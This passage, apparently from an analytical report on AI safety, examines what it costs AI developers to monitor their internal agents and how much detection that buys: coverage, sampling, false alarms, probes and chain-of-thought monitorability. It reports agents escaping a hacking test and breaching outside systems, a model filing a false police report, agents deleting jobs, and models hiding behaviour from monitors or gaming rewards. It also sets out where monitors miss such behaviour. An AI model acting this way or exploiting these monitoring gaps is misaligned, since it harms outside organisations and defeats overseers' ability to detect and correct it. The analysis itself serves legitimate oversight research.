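Misuse usually has a recognisable subject, so OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse can begin with a fast classifier that only determines whether a text is about biology, which rules out most traffic. Agent misbehaviour is harder to screen for because it can occur in any kind of task. Copying a file or opening a network connection may be part of an agent's job or may exceed its permissions, often depending on what the developer authorised. OpenAI's investigators can check this, but only in the cases that earlier layers pass on. Probes would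 avoid this problem if a model's internal state reliably showed that it was deceiving someone. OpenAI uses its random sample partly to find out how far that is true.

Developers also have far fewer real examples of models acting against their intentions than of attempted misuse. Anthropic could generate training data from written rules and test its classifiers on thousands of recorded misuse attempts. According to Diario TI, OpenAI evaluates its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, and its post gives no detection rates. Probes that do well on synthetic cases may do worse on real ones, as the results with long prompts suggest.

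Training adds a further risk because reinforcement learning changes the model itself, while a user can change only the prompt. If the scoring penalises whatever a monitor flags, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. OpenAI says it has seen this happen with written reasoning, so when a monitor flags a sample during training, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the run. That removes one incentive to conceal misbehaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that reasoning will remain informative. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that if the decrease in monitorability seen in GPT-6 Astra continues in future models, the company expects to have much less confidence in detecting many forms of misbehaviour with its current systems. Less informative reasoning would affect the reviewer most in the four-layer design, because the chain of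 thought is a large part of what it reads.

False alarms do less harm in internal monitoring than in misuse classifiers. A misuse classifier that blocks a harmless request fails a customer, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind strictly limit how often theirs may do so. A false alarm from an asynchronous internal monitor uses only compute until an alert reaches a person, so a developer can set its probes to flag far more than customers would tolerate. In the invented case, flagging 20% of activity instead of 5% adds only 1.6 percentage points to the overhead. Staff time for reviewing alerts is harder to increase. Diario TI reports that false alarms still prevent OpenAI from running staff alerts around the clock for every workload.

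## What developers say they monitor and what it costs them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described how they monitor the agents they use internally. Diario TI (2026) compared their disclosures up to 30 October and found that all three use AI models as monitors and rely heavily on reading the chain of thought. Only OpenAI appears to have published how much compute its monitoring uses. The table summarises the companies' own accounts.

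| Developer and date | What the monitoring covers | Monitor | Speed | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Serious cases reach a person within 30 minutes | None found |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above; all inference with tools for GPT-6 Astra | Probes, then automated investigators | Aims to alert within 30 minutes | Roughly 20% of monitored inference |
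| OpenAI, October 2026 | All reinforcement learning, evaluations and tool use for models at Astra's level or above; all internal Codex traffic; most work by models above GPT-5.5 Thinking | Probes, then a reviewer that apparently runs on GPT-5.6 Sol | Top-priority alerts usually arrive within 15 minutes, where paging is on | No new figure found |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Most high-risk internal use, with no percentage; a 0.2% sample of some traffic | Models weaker than the ones they monitor | After the session | None found |
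| Google DeepMind, June 2026 | About a million coding-agent tasks in a prototype; the Gemini Spark agent | AI models | After the task in the prototype, live for Gemini Spark | None found |

### OpenAI before and after the July incident

In March 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.4 Thinking was reviewing 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor read the whole session, including the chain of thought, and serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, an article on a safety analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, describes this review as offline because it happens after the session ends.

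This was probably an expensive way to monitor. GPT-5.4 Thinking was among OpenAI's most powerful models at the time, and OpenAI staff said that several monitors, including older models, read each session. In the earlier worked example, one reading by a model as expensive as the agent adds 15% to the cost of the session. Two readings would add 30%, more than the 20% OpenAI later reported for its new system. But OpenAI's real sessions may be longer than the example, which would lower the 15% and 30% figures.

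The 99.9% figure applied only to coding. OpenAI explained in August that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal deployments and reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models, and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. The July incident began when agents running a research model that OpenAI used only internally escaped from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Diario TI reports that OpenAI acknowledged its misalignment monitors were not running in those evaluations.

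A developer can therefore report almost complete coverage of one workload while monitoring little of its inference overall. If a developer monitors only internal coding, and coding makes up a fifth of its inference, 99.9% coverage of coding gives a *k* of only about 0.2. Evaluations may use much less compute than coding, so monitoring them too might barely change *k*, but in July they needed monitoring most.

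OpenAI then changed the rule to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it determined that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, which The Next Web explains as the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without help. From then on, OpenAI required monitoring of all Astra inference with tools, whatever the purpose.

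By the end of October, OpenAI was also monitoring most work by any model it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November, it said it was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. OpenAI had already said in March that it monitored nearly all internal coding traffic, so most of the growth in *k* since then has probably come from training and evaluations. That growth could be large, because reinforcement learning uses so much inference to generate samples.

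OpenAI's monitoring rules depend on how capable the model is and whether it has tools. This is a reasonable way to limit costs, since a model without tools can do little except produce text. But the capability threshold has to move as models improve. A model that OpenAI considers too weak to need monitoring this year may be as capable as one it considered dangerous two years earlier.

### How quickly people respond

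OpenAI sends top-priority alerts to its security and training teams, usually within 15 minutes. According to Diario TI's account of the October post, only alerts about training runs for the most advanced models can page on-duty staff at any hour. Alerts about other traffic wait until working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic.

Internal Codex use includes agents that write code for AI research, so this affects the main case considered here. OpenAI has a model read all of that traffic, but the result is mostly a record for later study. Monitoring uses the same compute whether anyone responds in 15 minutes or the next morning, so an overhead figure would not show how quickly staff respond. OpenAI's August rule told staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a critical alert was a false alarm. In October it was working on a safeguard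 that would pause the activity automatically if nobody had dismissed the alert in that time, which would make the response less dependent on staffing.

OpenAI also tested what the new system would have done in July by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

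Thirty hours would have been ample time to stop the agents. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, nobody has published an independent check, and the company had expanded the system in response to this incident. The replay also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from better monitors and how much from having any monitor running. If the March system would have caught the escape too, OpenAI's mistake was the gap in coverage, and preventing the escape would not have required a monitor that used more compute.

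### What the 20% includes

OpenAI published the 20% figure as a current estimate on 18 August, less than two weeks after extending the monitoring requirement for Astra. It gave no range and did not explain how it measured the compute. No later figure appears to exist.

OpenAI's published figure is plausible. In the worked session, a monitor that reread a 200-step transcript every ten steps, with caching, had an overhead of 21%. A single reading at the end of a session of about 140 steps, by a model at the same price, would have an overhead of almost exactly 20%. The figure is therefore compatible with both frequent review of long sessions and a single review of shorter ones, so nobody outside OpenAI can use it to work out how closely the monitors read.

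Outsiders don't know how OpenAI divides the money between its reviewer and its investigating agents, so they can't tell how much a cheaper reviewer would save.

OpenAI hasn't directly announced which model does most of the monitoring, but Diario TI reports that it compared monitors built on three versions of GPT-5.6 and had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol. This suggests Sol is the usual monitor. If so, OpenAI has gone from monitoring its coding agents with one of its most powerful models to monitoring Astra with a weaker one. Sol also costs more per token than Luna, the cheapest of the three, so OpenAI would not have chosen it on price alone.

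The overhead percentage could also fall while OpenAI uses more compute on monitoring. For example, if it monitors 20 units of inference at 20% overhead, monitoring uses 4 units of compute. Adding 20 units of simpler work at 5% would use 1 more unit and lower the average overhead to 12.5%. Someone who compared only the percentages would think OpenAI had cut back on monitoring, even though it had doubled the amount of inference it monitors and used a quarter more compute to do so.

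The company's other statements about cost are vaguer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted in the newsletter thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. If he meant "shifted" literally, the compute came from existing work rather than new chips. That would fit the spokesperson's statement that customers won't pay for the monitoring.

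That statement, however, was about internal research. OpenAI has since adapted the system for customers who use its most capable models with tools. According to NDTV Profit, the external version can pause a conversation and show the user why, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. It does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers, which saves staff time, but the monitoring still uses compute. The spokesperson's answer did not address whether the price of Astra includes that compute.

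The 20% also excludes the cost of the changes OpenAI made alongside the monitors. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards for research environments, mainly by isolating them better, took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Two weeks is 3.8% of a year, close to the 4% that monitoring added to the hypothetical developer's compute bill in the first section. The two losses aren't equivalent, because chips can do other work during a pause. Still, if a year of monitoring prevents one such interruption, the research time saved may make up for a good part of the monitoring's cost.

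### Anthropic reviews sessions afterwards

Anthropic's most detailed account is in a risk report published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). According to Diario TI's summary of the report, an automated system reads transcripts of internal use after the fact, and the monitors are weaker than the models they review. A separate monitor searches training data for signs that a model has cheated to get a higher reward. Anthropic doesn't train its models against that monitor, for the same reason that OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged when a training sample raises a flag.

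According to the report, most high-risk internal use is on systems that Anthropic monitors, but it gives no percentage and uses Anthropic's own definition of high risk. For some of the remaining traffic, the monitors check only a random 0.2%. The traffic sampled at this rate included the incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking tests.

A sample of that size takes very little compute. If a full review takes 15% as much compute as the inference it covers, as in the worked session, reviewing one session in 500 takes 0.03%. The developer learns about common behaviour from such a sample, but almost nothing about rare events. If the developer samples by session, a single bad session has a 0.2% chance of being included. Misbehaviour that occurs in 100 sessions has an 18% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, and it would have to occur in nearly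 350 for that chance to reach half. The monitor would then still have to recognise it. OpenAI randomly samples 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag, which is 25 times the rate, and those probes have already checked all the activity.

Anthropic can use the 0.2% to learn whether its models have a widespread bad habit, but was always unlikely to catch the hacking incidents with it. Like OpenAI's, those incidents happened in evaluations, where developers deliberately give models dangerous tasks and where both companies had less monitoring than in everyday coding. Anthropic's report also disclosed a gap in its safeguards against misuse, which are separate from monitors for misaligned agents. The Next Web reports that for eleven months the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats by contractors. There too, Anthropic had built and paid for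 a safeguard but did not run it on part of its own traffic.

Anthropic had been monitoring internal coding for some time. Its February risk report lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, and separate monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Another of its 2026 risk documents lists blocking measures, including classifiers in internal deployments and AI-assisted review of pull requests, separately from asynchronous monitoring. Anthropic therefore holds up some actions until a check is complete, even though its main monitoring runs afterwards. None of these documents is known to give a compute cost.

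Human review is a small part of the system. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. At a guess of ten minutes each, that takes five hours. A monitor's risk score can arrive after another employee has approved or merged the code, so the company may use it only to learn what has already happened.

According to Anthropic's October account of unintended actions, one of its models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. It is unclear whether a monitor ever read the session. If the delay was in finding the case rather than in reading a summary of it, having monitors read more sessions would have helped more than hiring more reviewers.

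Since the risk report, Anthropic has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. The company had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier for them. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were awaiting human review and others needed a newer version of the classifier. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

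These changes make the 0.2% figure partly out of date, but their cost can't be calculated. Weaker monitors should reduce the overhead if they are also cheaper to run. Anthropic may also trust the weaker models more, in which case some of its saving is a side effect of a safety decision.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published the *AI Control Roadmap*, a plan for controlling its own agents, on 18 June (Google DeepMind, 2026). The *Roadmap* describes a prototype that reviews coding agents' work asynchronously and sends findings to people. The prototype had analysed a million coding tasks by the time the plan was published. The company sorts each flagged event by the type of threat it might represent.

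Without knowing how many tasks Google's agents performed in the same period, readers can't work out what share the million tasks represent. They can still roughly estimate the cost. At the list prices used for the worked session, having a model of the same price read each finished transcript once would cost about $0.5 million for a million 50-step sessions and $1.7 million for a million 200-step sessions. Google would presumably pay less because it runs its models on its own hardware. Either amount is trivial for a company of that size, so the number of tasks alone is weak evidence of how much Google is prepared to spend.

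The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reports that most of what the prototype flagged came from agents misunderstanding an instruction or being overzealous, not from harmful intent. Such mistakes can still do damage, for example when an agent deletes data by accident, and Google DeepMind has deployed the system as a live monitor on its Gemini Spark agent partly to catch them. Preventing these accidents helps justify the cost of monitoring, even for a developer that doubts its models will ever turn against it.

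Google DeepMind's roadmap ties stronger measures to more capable models. It has four levels of detection, D1 to D4, based on how well the model could avoid detection, and three levels of prevention and response, R1 to R3, based on how well it could carry out an attack. Higher levels will probably cost more, because they are meant for models that are harder to catch and would do more harm. The company is not known to have set a budget for any level.

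In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Google DeepMind's security chief, John Flynn, calls for monitors that can recognise an agent's normal behaviour in any given task and quickly cut off its access when it departs from that. Such a monitor has to run while the agent works, so the developer can't use the large discounts for computing that can wait. Flynn told Fortune that part of the plan was already in use. Diario TI reports that the company has not specified which measures, and it found no published outside review of the company's monitoring.

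Meta and xAI do not appear to have said publicly how much of their internal agents' work they monitor, or what it costs. Meta did take part in a pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave it access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. Meta has therefore been more open about the risk that monitoring is supposed to reduce than xAI is known to have been, but what Meta spends on monitoring is still not public, as far as is known.

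### Outside reviews and missing figures

Outsiders have examined the monitoring at two companies. METR (2026) reports that David Rein, a member of its staff, spent three weeks in March testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two reviewers had access to OpenAI's code and monitor prompts, interviewed about a dozen employees, and put much of their effort into estimating what fraction of agents' inference OpenAI actually monitored. Both reviews found gaps in coverage, some of which the companies have since fixed.

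METR judged that nothing it found at Anthropic in March severely undermined the main claims of the risk report it was checking. It was more critical in October, after reviewing Anthropic's August report. According to Diario TI, METR agreed that the risk was low but attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the safeguards. If that is right, the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove that Anthropic's present spending is sufficient, because more capable models would remove the main source of safety.

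The OpenAI exercise covered the system as it stood on 21 July. The reviewers did not evaluate the changes then in progress, which produced the system to which the 20% applies. Outsiders have therefore examined OpenAI's earlier monitoring in depth, but no published review appears to have tested the newer system or checked how much compute it uses. Before publication, both companies could also remove information they considered confidential. Only OpenAI's staff saw the full 61-page report on its monitoring.

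No developer appears to publish monitoring's share of its total compute. Assuming half of OpenAI's compute goes to inference and the 20% figure is accurate, monitoring would add 2% to its total compute if it covered a fifth of inference, and 8% if it covered four-fifths. In August, before the later expansion, the lower end seemed more likely because the new requirements did not cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which use a great deal of inference.

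For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even an overhead figure is unavailable. Google DeepMind proposes to judge monitoring by its coverage, its ability to detect misbehaviour and its response time. These are sensible measures of performance, but a company could report all three without revealing whether its monitoring used 1% of its compute or 20%.

OpenAI's cost figure also comes without any measure of how much misbehaviour its monitors miss. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats monitoring during training and internal use as one way the company measures alignment, so its monitors also provide research data. But the number of flags can fall either because a model behaves better or because the monitor has become worse at detecting misbehaviour. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged when describing its March system that it could not yet confidently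 measure how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in real traffic. It said it would need more deliberate tests, in which the developer knows in advance which sessions contain misbehaviour.

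## How much detection more compute buys

A developer with more compute for monitoring can have its monitors read more sessions, reason for longer or review the work sooner. It can also switch to a stronger monitor or train a better one. No developer appears to have published how much recall each of these adds per unit of compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from arithmetic, a few experiments and the incidents companies have disclosed.

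### Reading more sessions

Suppose a model misbehaves in *n* sessions, and the developer picks a random share *s* of all sessions for a monitor to read. Each harmful session has a chance of 1 − *s* of staying out of the sample. If the picks are independent, the chance that all of them stay out is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, so the monitor reads at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for five sampling rates. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic used all five on different kinds of internal traffic in the period the report covers. The overhead column assumes that reviewing a session takes 15% as much compute as running it, as in the earlier example.

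| Share of sessions read | Overhead | 1 harmful session | 10 harmful sessions | 100 harmful sessions | 1,000 harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 5% | 0.75% | 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 25% | 3.8% | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 100% | 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sampling can detect frequent faults with little compute. If a fault appears in 1,000 sessions, sampling 0.2% of all sessions gives the developer an 86% chance of reading an example, at an overhead of 0.03%. If there are only ten harmful sessions, raising the sampled share from 0.2% to 5% increases the chance of detection by 38 percentage points and adds less than one point of overhead. Going from 25% to 100% increases it by only 6 points and adds 11 points of overhead.

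If only one session is dangerous and sessions are picked for review at random, the chance of reading the dangerous one equals the share of sessions read, so the last tenth of coverage adds as much to that chance as the first. A developer worried about a single successful attempt to steal a model's weights therefore needs something that checks every session, even if that is only a probe.

The table assumes that the monitor recognises every harmful session it reads. If it recognises only a fraction *h* of them (its recall), the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *s* × *h*)ⁿ. At a 5% sampling rate and 100 harmful sessions, a monitor with 90% recall has a 99% chance of catching at least one. With 1% recall, the chance drops to 5%.

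Anthropic's risk report, as thezvi summarises it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that a model would have to think about a catastrophic act so often before succeeding that a monitor would catch it at least once. This argument relies on a large *n*. Thezvi doubts it, partly because the dangerous kind of misalignment might look much like the kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If he is right, *h* is close to zero for the sessions that matter, and a large *n* helps very little.

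The same newsletter cites a case in which repetition did not lead to detection. Claude models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and broke into real organisations' systems in three incidents, but Anthropic noticed only in a retrospective review. A 0.2% sample of those runs would contain about 280 of them. However, a monitor looking for misbehaviour by the model had little reason to flag the open connection, which was a mistake by the people who set up the test. Such a monitor should have flagged the break-ins, but those were rare.

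Anthropic later searched for such incidents with a method much better suited to rare events. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. A random sample of the same size, 1.9% of the transcripts, would have had about a 7% chance of including any of the four if each incident had been confined to one transcript. But Anthropic could design the scan only because it already knew what such an incident looked like.

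Reading or at least recording everything also helps a developer find out later what happened. In a case that rud.is describes, an agent at Anthropic deleted many computing jobs on a sensitive cluster, outside the company's automated monitoring. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

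### Stronger monitors and longer reasoning

The broadest public study of what a monitor gains from extra compute is OpenAI's, published in December 2025. It used 13 evaluations spanning 24 environments. In some evaluations, the researchers changed the agent's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell from the agent's reasoning why its behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a particular theorem, and asked the monitor to identify the steps the agent had taken. The rest asked the monitor to predict something the researchers could measure directly, such as whether the agent had cheated on a coding task.

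Many different monitors then examined the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models did better when they reasoned for longer. In a separate comparison with o4-mini as the agent, monitors improved faster with extra reasoning when they could read the agent's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and answers. A developer that gives its monitors only action logs should therefore expect a smaller improvement from extra reasoning.

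Longer reasoning is also cheap when a monitor reads each session only once. In the worked session, quadrupling the monitor's output raises the cost of the review from $1.70 to $2.00 and the overhead from 15% to 18%. If the monitor reviews each of the 200 steps, the developer pays for the extra reasoning 200 times.

OpenAI's monitorability score limits what these results show about real traffic. It multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate scores 0.81, and so does one with 82% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. On a million harmless sessions, the first would raise 100,000 false alarms and the second 10,000. Averages also hide weak spots. Agents were very hard to monitor in Scruples, an evaluation that tests for reasoning about how to please the user. Each evaluation also covers a single kind of behaviour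 in an artificial setting, which a model may recognise as a test.

OpenAI's October 2026 post is closer to practice. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on the smaller models in its family, Terra and Luna, according to Diario TI. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the lead came from tuning the monitoring prompt for Sol. The comparison therefore supports using Sol with that prompt, but it doesn't show how far a smaller model would catch up if engineers put the same effort into a prompt for it. They would do that work once, while a larger monitor costs more in every session.

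A developer could instead have a cheaper monitor read each session more than once. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful sessions and a second reading makes independent mistakes, the two readings together catch 96%. If both readings miss the same sessions, the developer pays twice as much and still catches only 80%. Real monitors fall between these two cases. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) reports clear gains from ensembles, which combine several readings by one model or by different models. More elaborate methods, such as a monitor that investigates with tools or two monitors that debate each other, had not yet beaten simple ensembles.

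A stronger monitor may be harder to trust. The model behind most of the July incident was comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, so a monitor built on Sol is roughly the same class of system as the agents it was meant to catch. OpenAI's study describes the ideal as a weaker but trusted monitor that compensates by using more compute. The study's results on longer reasoning suggest that this works to some extent, but they don't establish that more reasoning could fully make up for the monitor's weakness.

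### Making the agent easier to read

Compute spent on the agent can also improve detection. In its study, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of a hundred. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. OpenAI then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. At equal ability, smaller models reasoned for longer and were easier to monitor. The extra inference they needed is the monitorability tax. A larger model does more computing for each token, so it may be able to work out more of a problem without writing it down.

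Suppose a large model uses 100 units of compute on a job. A smaller model needs a quarter as much compute per token but writes six times as many tokens to reach the same result, so it uses 150 units. The tax is 50% of the large model's compute, more than twice OpenAI's monitoring overhead of 20%, and the monitor also has more reasoning to read. The figures for the two models are invented, and the tax could be small or even negative if the smaller model needed fewer tokens.

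The tax can also be measured as lost capability, because the developer could use the extra 50 units to let the large model reason for longer instead. OpenAI found that a smaller model given the same compute was slightly less capable but much easier to monitor. That looks like a good trade for routine work, but a developer will be more reluctant to make it for AI research, where a slightly more capable agent may be worth a lot. OpenAI trained each model only once, tested capability on tasks similar to the training tasks, and did not count the longer wait for an answer.

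Follow-up questions are a cheaper option because the developer pays for them only when it wants a closer look. After the agent has answered, the developer asks it a question, such as whether it did anything suspicious, and a monitor reads the new chain of thought. This improved monitorability across four OpenAI models, especially when the agent had reasoned little the first time, and repeating the question helped further. The improvement was smaller when monitors saw only the agent's reply than when they also saw its reasoning. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. If the agent's cache is still available, a question costs about as much as the 18-cent self-review in the worked session. Like self-review, it relies on an untrusted model.

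### Reviewing sooner

Faster review leaves recall unchanged but gives staff more time to prevent harm. In OpenAI's replay of the July incident, the alert came more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face.

Because there were 30 hours to spare, a daily review that recognised the escape would also have left at least six hours to respond before the breach. The replay is therefore stronger evidence for monitoring evaluations at all than for monitoring them every few minutes. But some damage would have come before any alert, because the agents reached the internet by exploiting weaknesses in OpenAI's shared infrastructure.

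Anthropic's incidents support the same conclusion. According to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident then known took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and later found an incident from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Cutting the delay from months to a day would have captured most of the benefit, and would still have allowed the use of discounts for computing that can wait.

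Shorter intervals between reviews help catch harm that happens quickly. Suppose a monitor reviews a session every 30 minutes and the agent needs ten minutes to go from its first suspicious step to irreversible damage. If the timing is random, a review falls within those ten minutes a third of the time. Reviewing every ten minutes would always produce a flag before the damage is complete, but often too late for a person to act. In the worked session, reviewing every five steps instead of every ten raises the cost of cached reading from $2.40 to $3.20, or from 21% of the session's cost to 29%. For the fastest actions, a developer gains more by blocking a few risky steps than by reviewing all steps more often.

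### Training a better monitor

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes investing in developing better monitors. Apollo writes in its agenda that, in the best case, developers would learn how to spend on the order of $10 million to $100 million to produce extremely good monitors for coding agents. This is a research goal rather than a costed plan. Apollo sells a monitoring product for AI agents called Watcher, so it has a commercial interest.

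Apollo gives several reasons to think that money can buy better monitors. Researchers can generate almost unlimited training data by giving an agent a hidden side task and using code to check whether the agent did it. They can also train a monitor against automated attackers, so each round of attacks gives the monitor something new to learn. And because progress on most of these problems can be measured with a score, AI agents may be able to take over much of the research early.

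Labels are the main difficulty. When code can't determine whether a session contains misbehaviour, another monitor has to, and the monitor being trained could inherit the labelling monitor's errors. Apollo tries to avoid this by giving the labelling monitor information that a deployed monitor wouldn't have, such as which failure the researchers inserted into the session. It also uses far more compute for labelling than would be practical in daily use. The inserted failures come from a library of more than 40 kinds, based on real incidents and theoretical concerns. A monitor trained this way should do well on those kinds, but it is much less certain how well it would do on one that nobody had thought of.

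Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a specific task, has already produced clear improvements in Apollo's early results. Automated research is less advanced. Apollo's agents sometimes work for more than ten hours, and their results range from surprisingly good to useless.

The price of training a monitor is modest for a large developer. Spread over 100 million sessions, $10 million to $100 million is 10 cents to $1 per session, or roughly 1% to 9% of the cost of the session in the worked example. Apollo's method transfers good reasoning from a frontier model into an open-weight model, which might also be cheaper to run. If the trained monitor halved the cost of a $1.70 review, the savings would cover $10 million after about 12 million sessions and $100 million after about 118 million, before counting any harm it prevented.

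Those sums hold only if the monitor remains useful. Researchers at Oxford and SaferAI warn, according to Help Net Security, that a new model behaves differently from the moment it goes live, while the monitor keeps judging it by the old model's behaviour until someone updates the rules. For this reason, Apollo wants data sources that it can refresh easily. A developer that releases a new agent every few months should expect to pay for part of the monitor's training again each time.

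Apollo will also help supply some of the missing evidence on how well current monitoring works. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, and thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company. Among other things, they will examine whether OpenAI could detect reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. Apollo plans to publish two reports, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

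### False alarms and the people who answer them

Even a 0.1% false alarm rate produces 1,000 false alerts on a million harmless sessions. If the traffic also contains ten harmful sessions and the monitor catches nine, then 9 of the 1,009 alerts are real, or about one in 112.

Anthropic's reported capacity for human review is far below that. Earlier accounts put it at roughly 30 summaries a week, and rud.is, citing the August risk report, puts it at about 50 transcripts a week. At 50 a week, reviewing 1,000 alerts would take 20 weeks. For reviewers to keep up if the million sessions all took place in one week, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Each time the number of weekly sessions doubles, the rate has to halve or the company has to find more reviewers.

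A stronger monitor doesn't automatically achieve such a rate. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detecting sabotage by AI agents, tested a monitor built on one of OpenAI's Sol models, which often gave the maximum suspicion score of 100. When harmless steps also score 100, no threshold can separate them from the harmful ones, and for some agents the study found no setting with a low false alarm rate. Claude Opus 5.5, also tested as a monitor, refused to assess about half of one agent's harmful steps and about 5% of its harmless ones. A refusal is therefore some evidence that a step is harmful, but a developer that treated every refusal as an alert would get about 50,000 false alarms from a million harmless steps.

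Using compute to investigate alerts can greatly reduce the number that reach people. Suppose an agent investigates each of the 1,000 false alarms, using as much compute per alert as the original session did. This adds just 0.1% to the overhead, and if the agent correctly dismisses 95% of the false alarms, only 50 remain. Anthropic's system also has an automated second stage. An earlier version of its first monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week, according to the newsletter savvymonk. If the current version raises a similar number, the second stage removes more than 99% of them before a person sees any. But an investigating agent can also dismiss real cases, which lowers recall. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and the agent dismisses one in ten of those, the system catches 81%.

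Human review isn't especially expensive either, but reviewers' expertise and attention are scarce. At ten minutes per alert, 1,000 alerts take 167 hours to review, or about four people's working week, while a million sessions like the one in the worked example cost $11.2 million. At Anthropic the reviewers are researchers who specialise in controlling untrusted AI, so reviewing alerts takes time from their research. A person who sees more than a hundred false alarms for each real one may also start to dismiss alerts too quickly. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that people who review an agent's code tend to accept the explanation the agent gives for it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher's view that people can't realistically monitor the volume of agents' activity without more AI.

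### What the transcript contains

Even a perfect monitor can extract only the information contained in what it reads. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formalizes this limit using the conditional mutual information *I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*), where *X* is the prompt, *Z* is the chain of thought and *O* is the model's final action or answer. This quantity measures how much the chain of thought reveals about *O* beyond what the prompt reveals. If it is zero, a monitor that predicts *O* from the prompt gains nothing by also reading the chain of thought, however capable the monitor is.

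The paper also distinguishes an ideal monitor, which makes the best possible use of the text, from a practical one with limited capacity. Using a larger monitor or letting it reason longer can narrow the gap between them, but can't raise the ideal monitor's performance. That limit appears to be falling for OpenAI's models. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

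When the reasoning reveals less, extra compute is better spent on other evidence, such as the agent's actions, system logs or internal state. *Telling FIBS* found that probes can detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that a model never puts into words. If that holds for the most advanced models, some of the best returns may come from probes, which are among the monitors that need the least compute to run, and the main expense will be collecting examples to train them on.

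## Agents that do AI research inside the company

A monitoring budget is hardest to set for a developer's own research agents. Thousands of them run at once, for hours at a time, on the systems the company uses to build its next models. When one does bad work, the fault can look like an ordinary research mistake.

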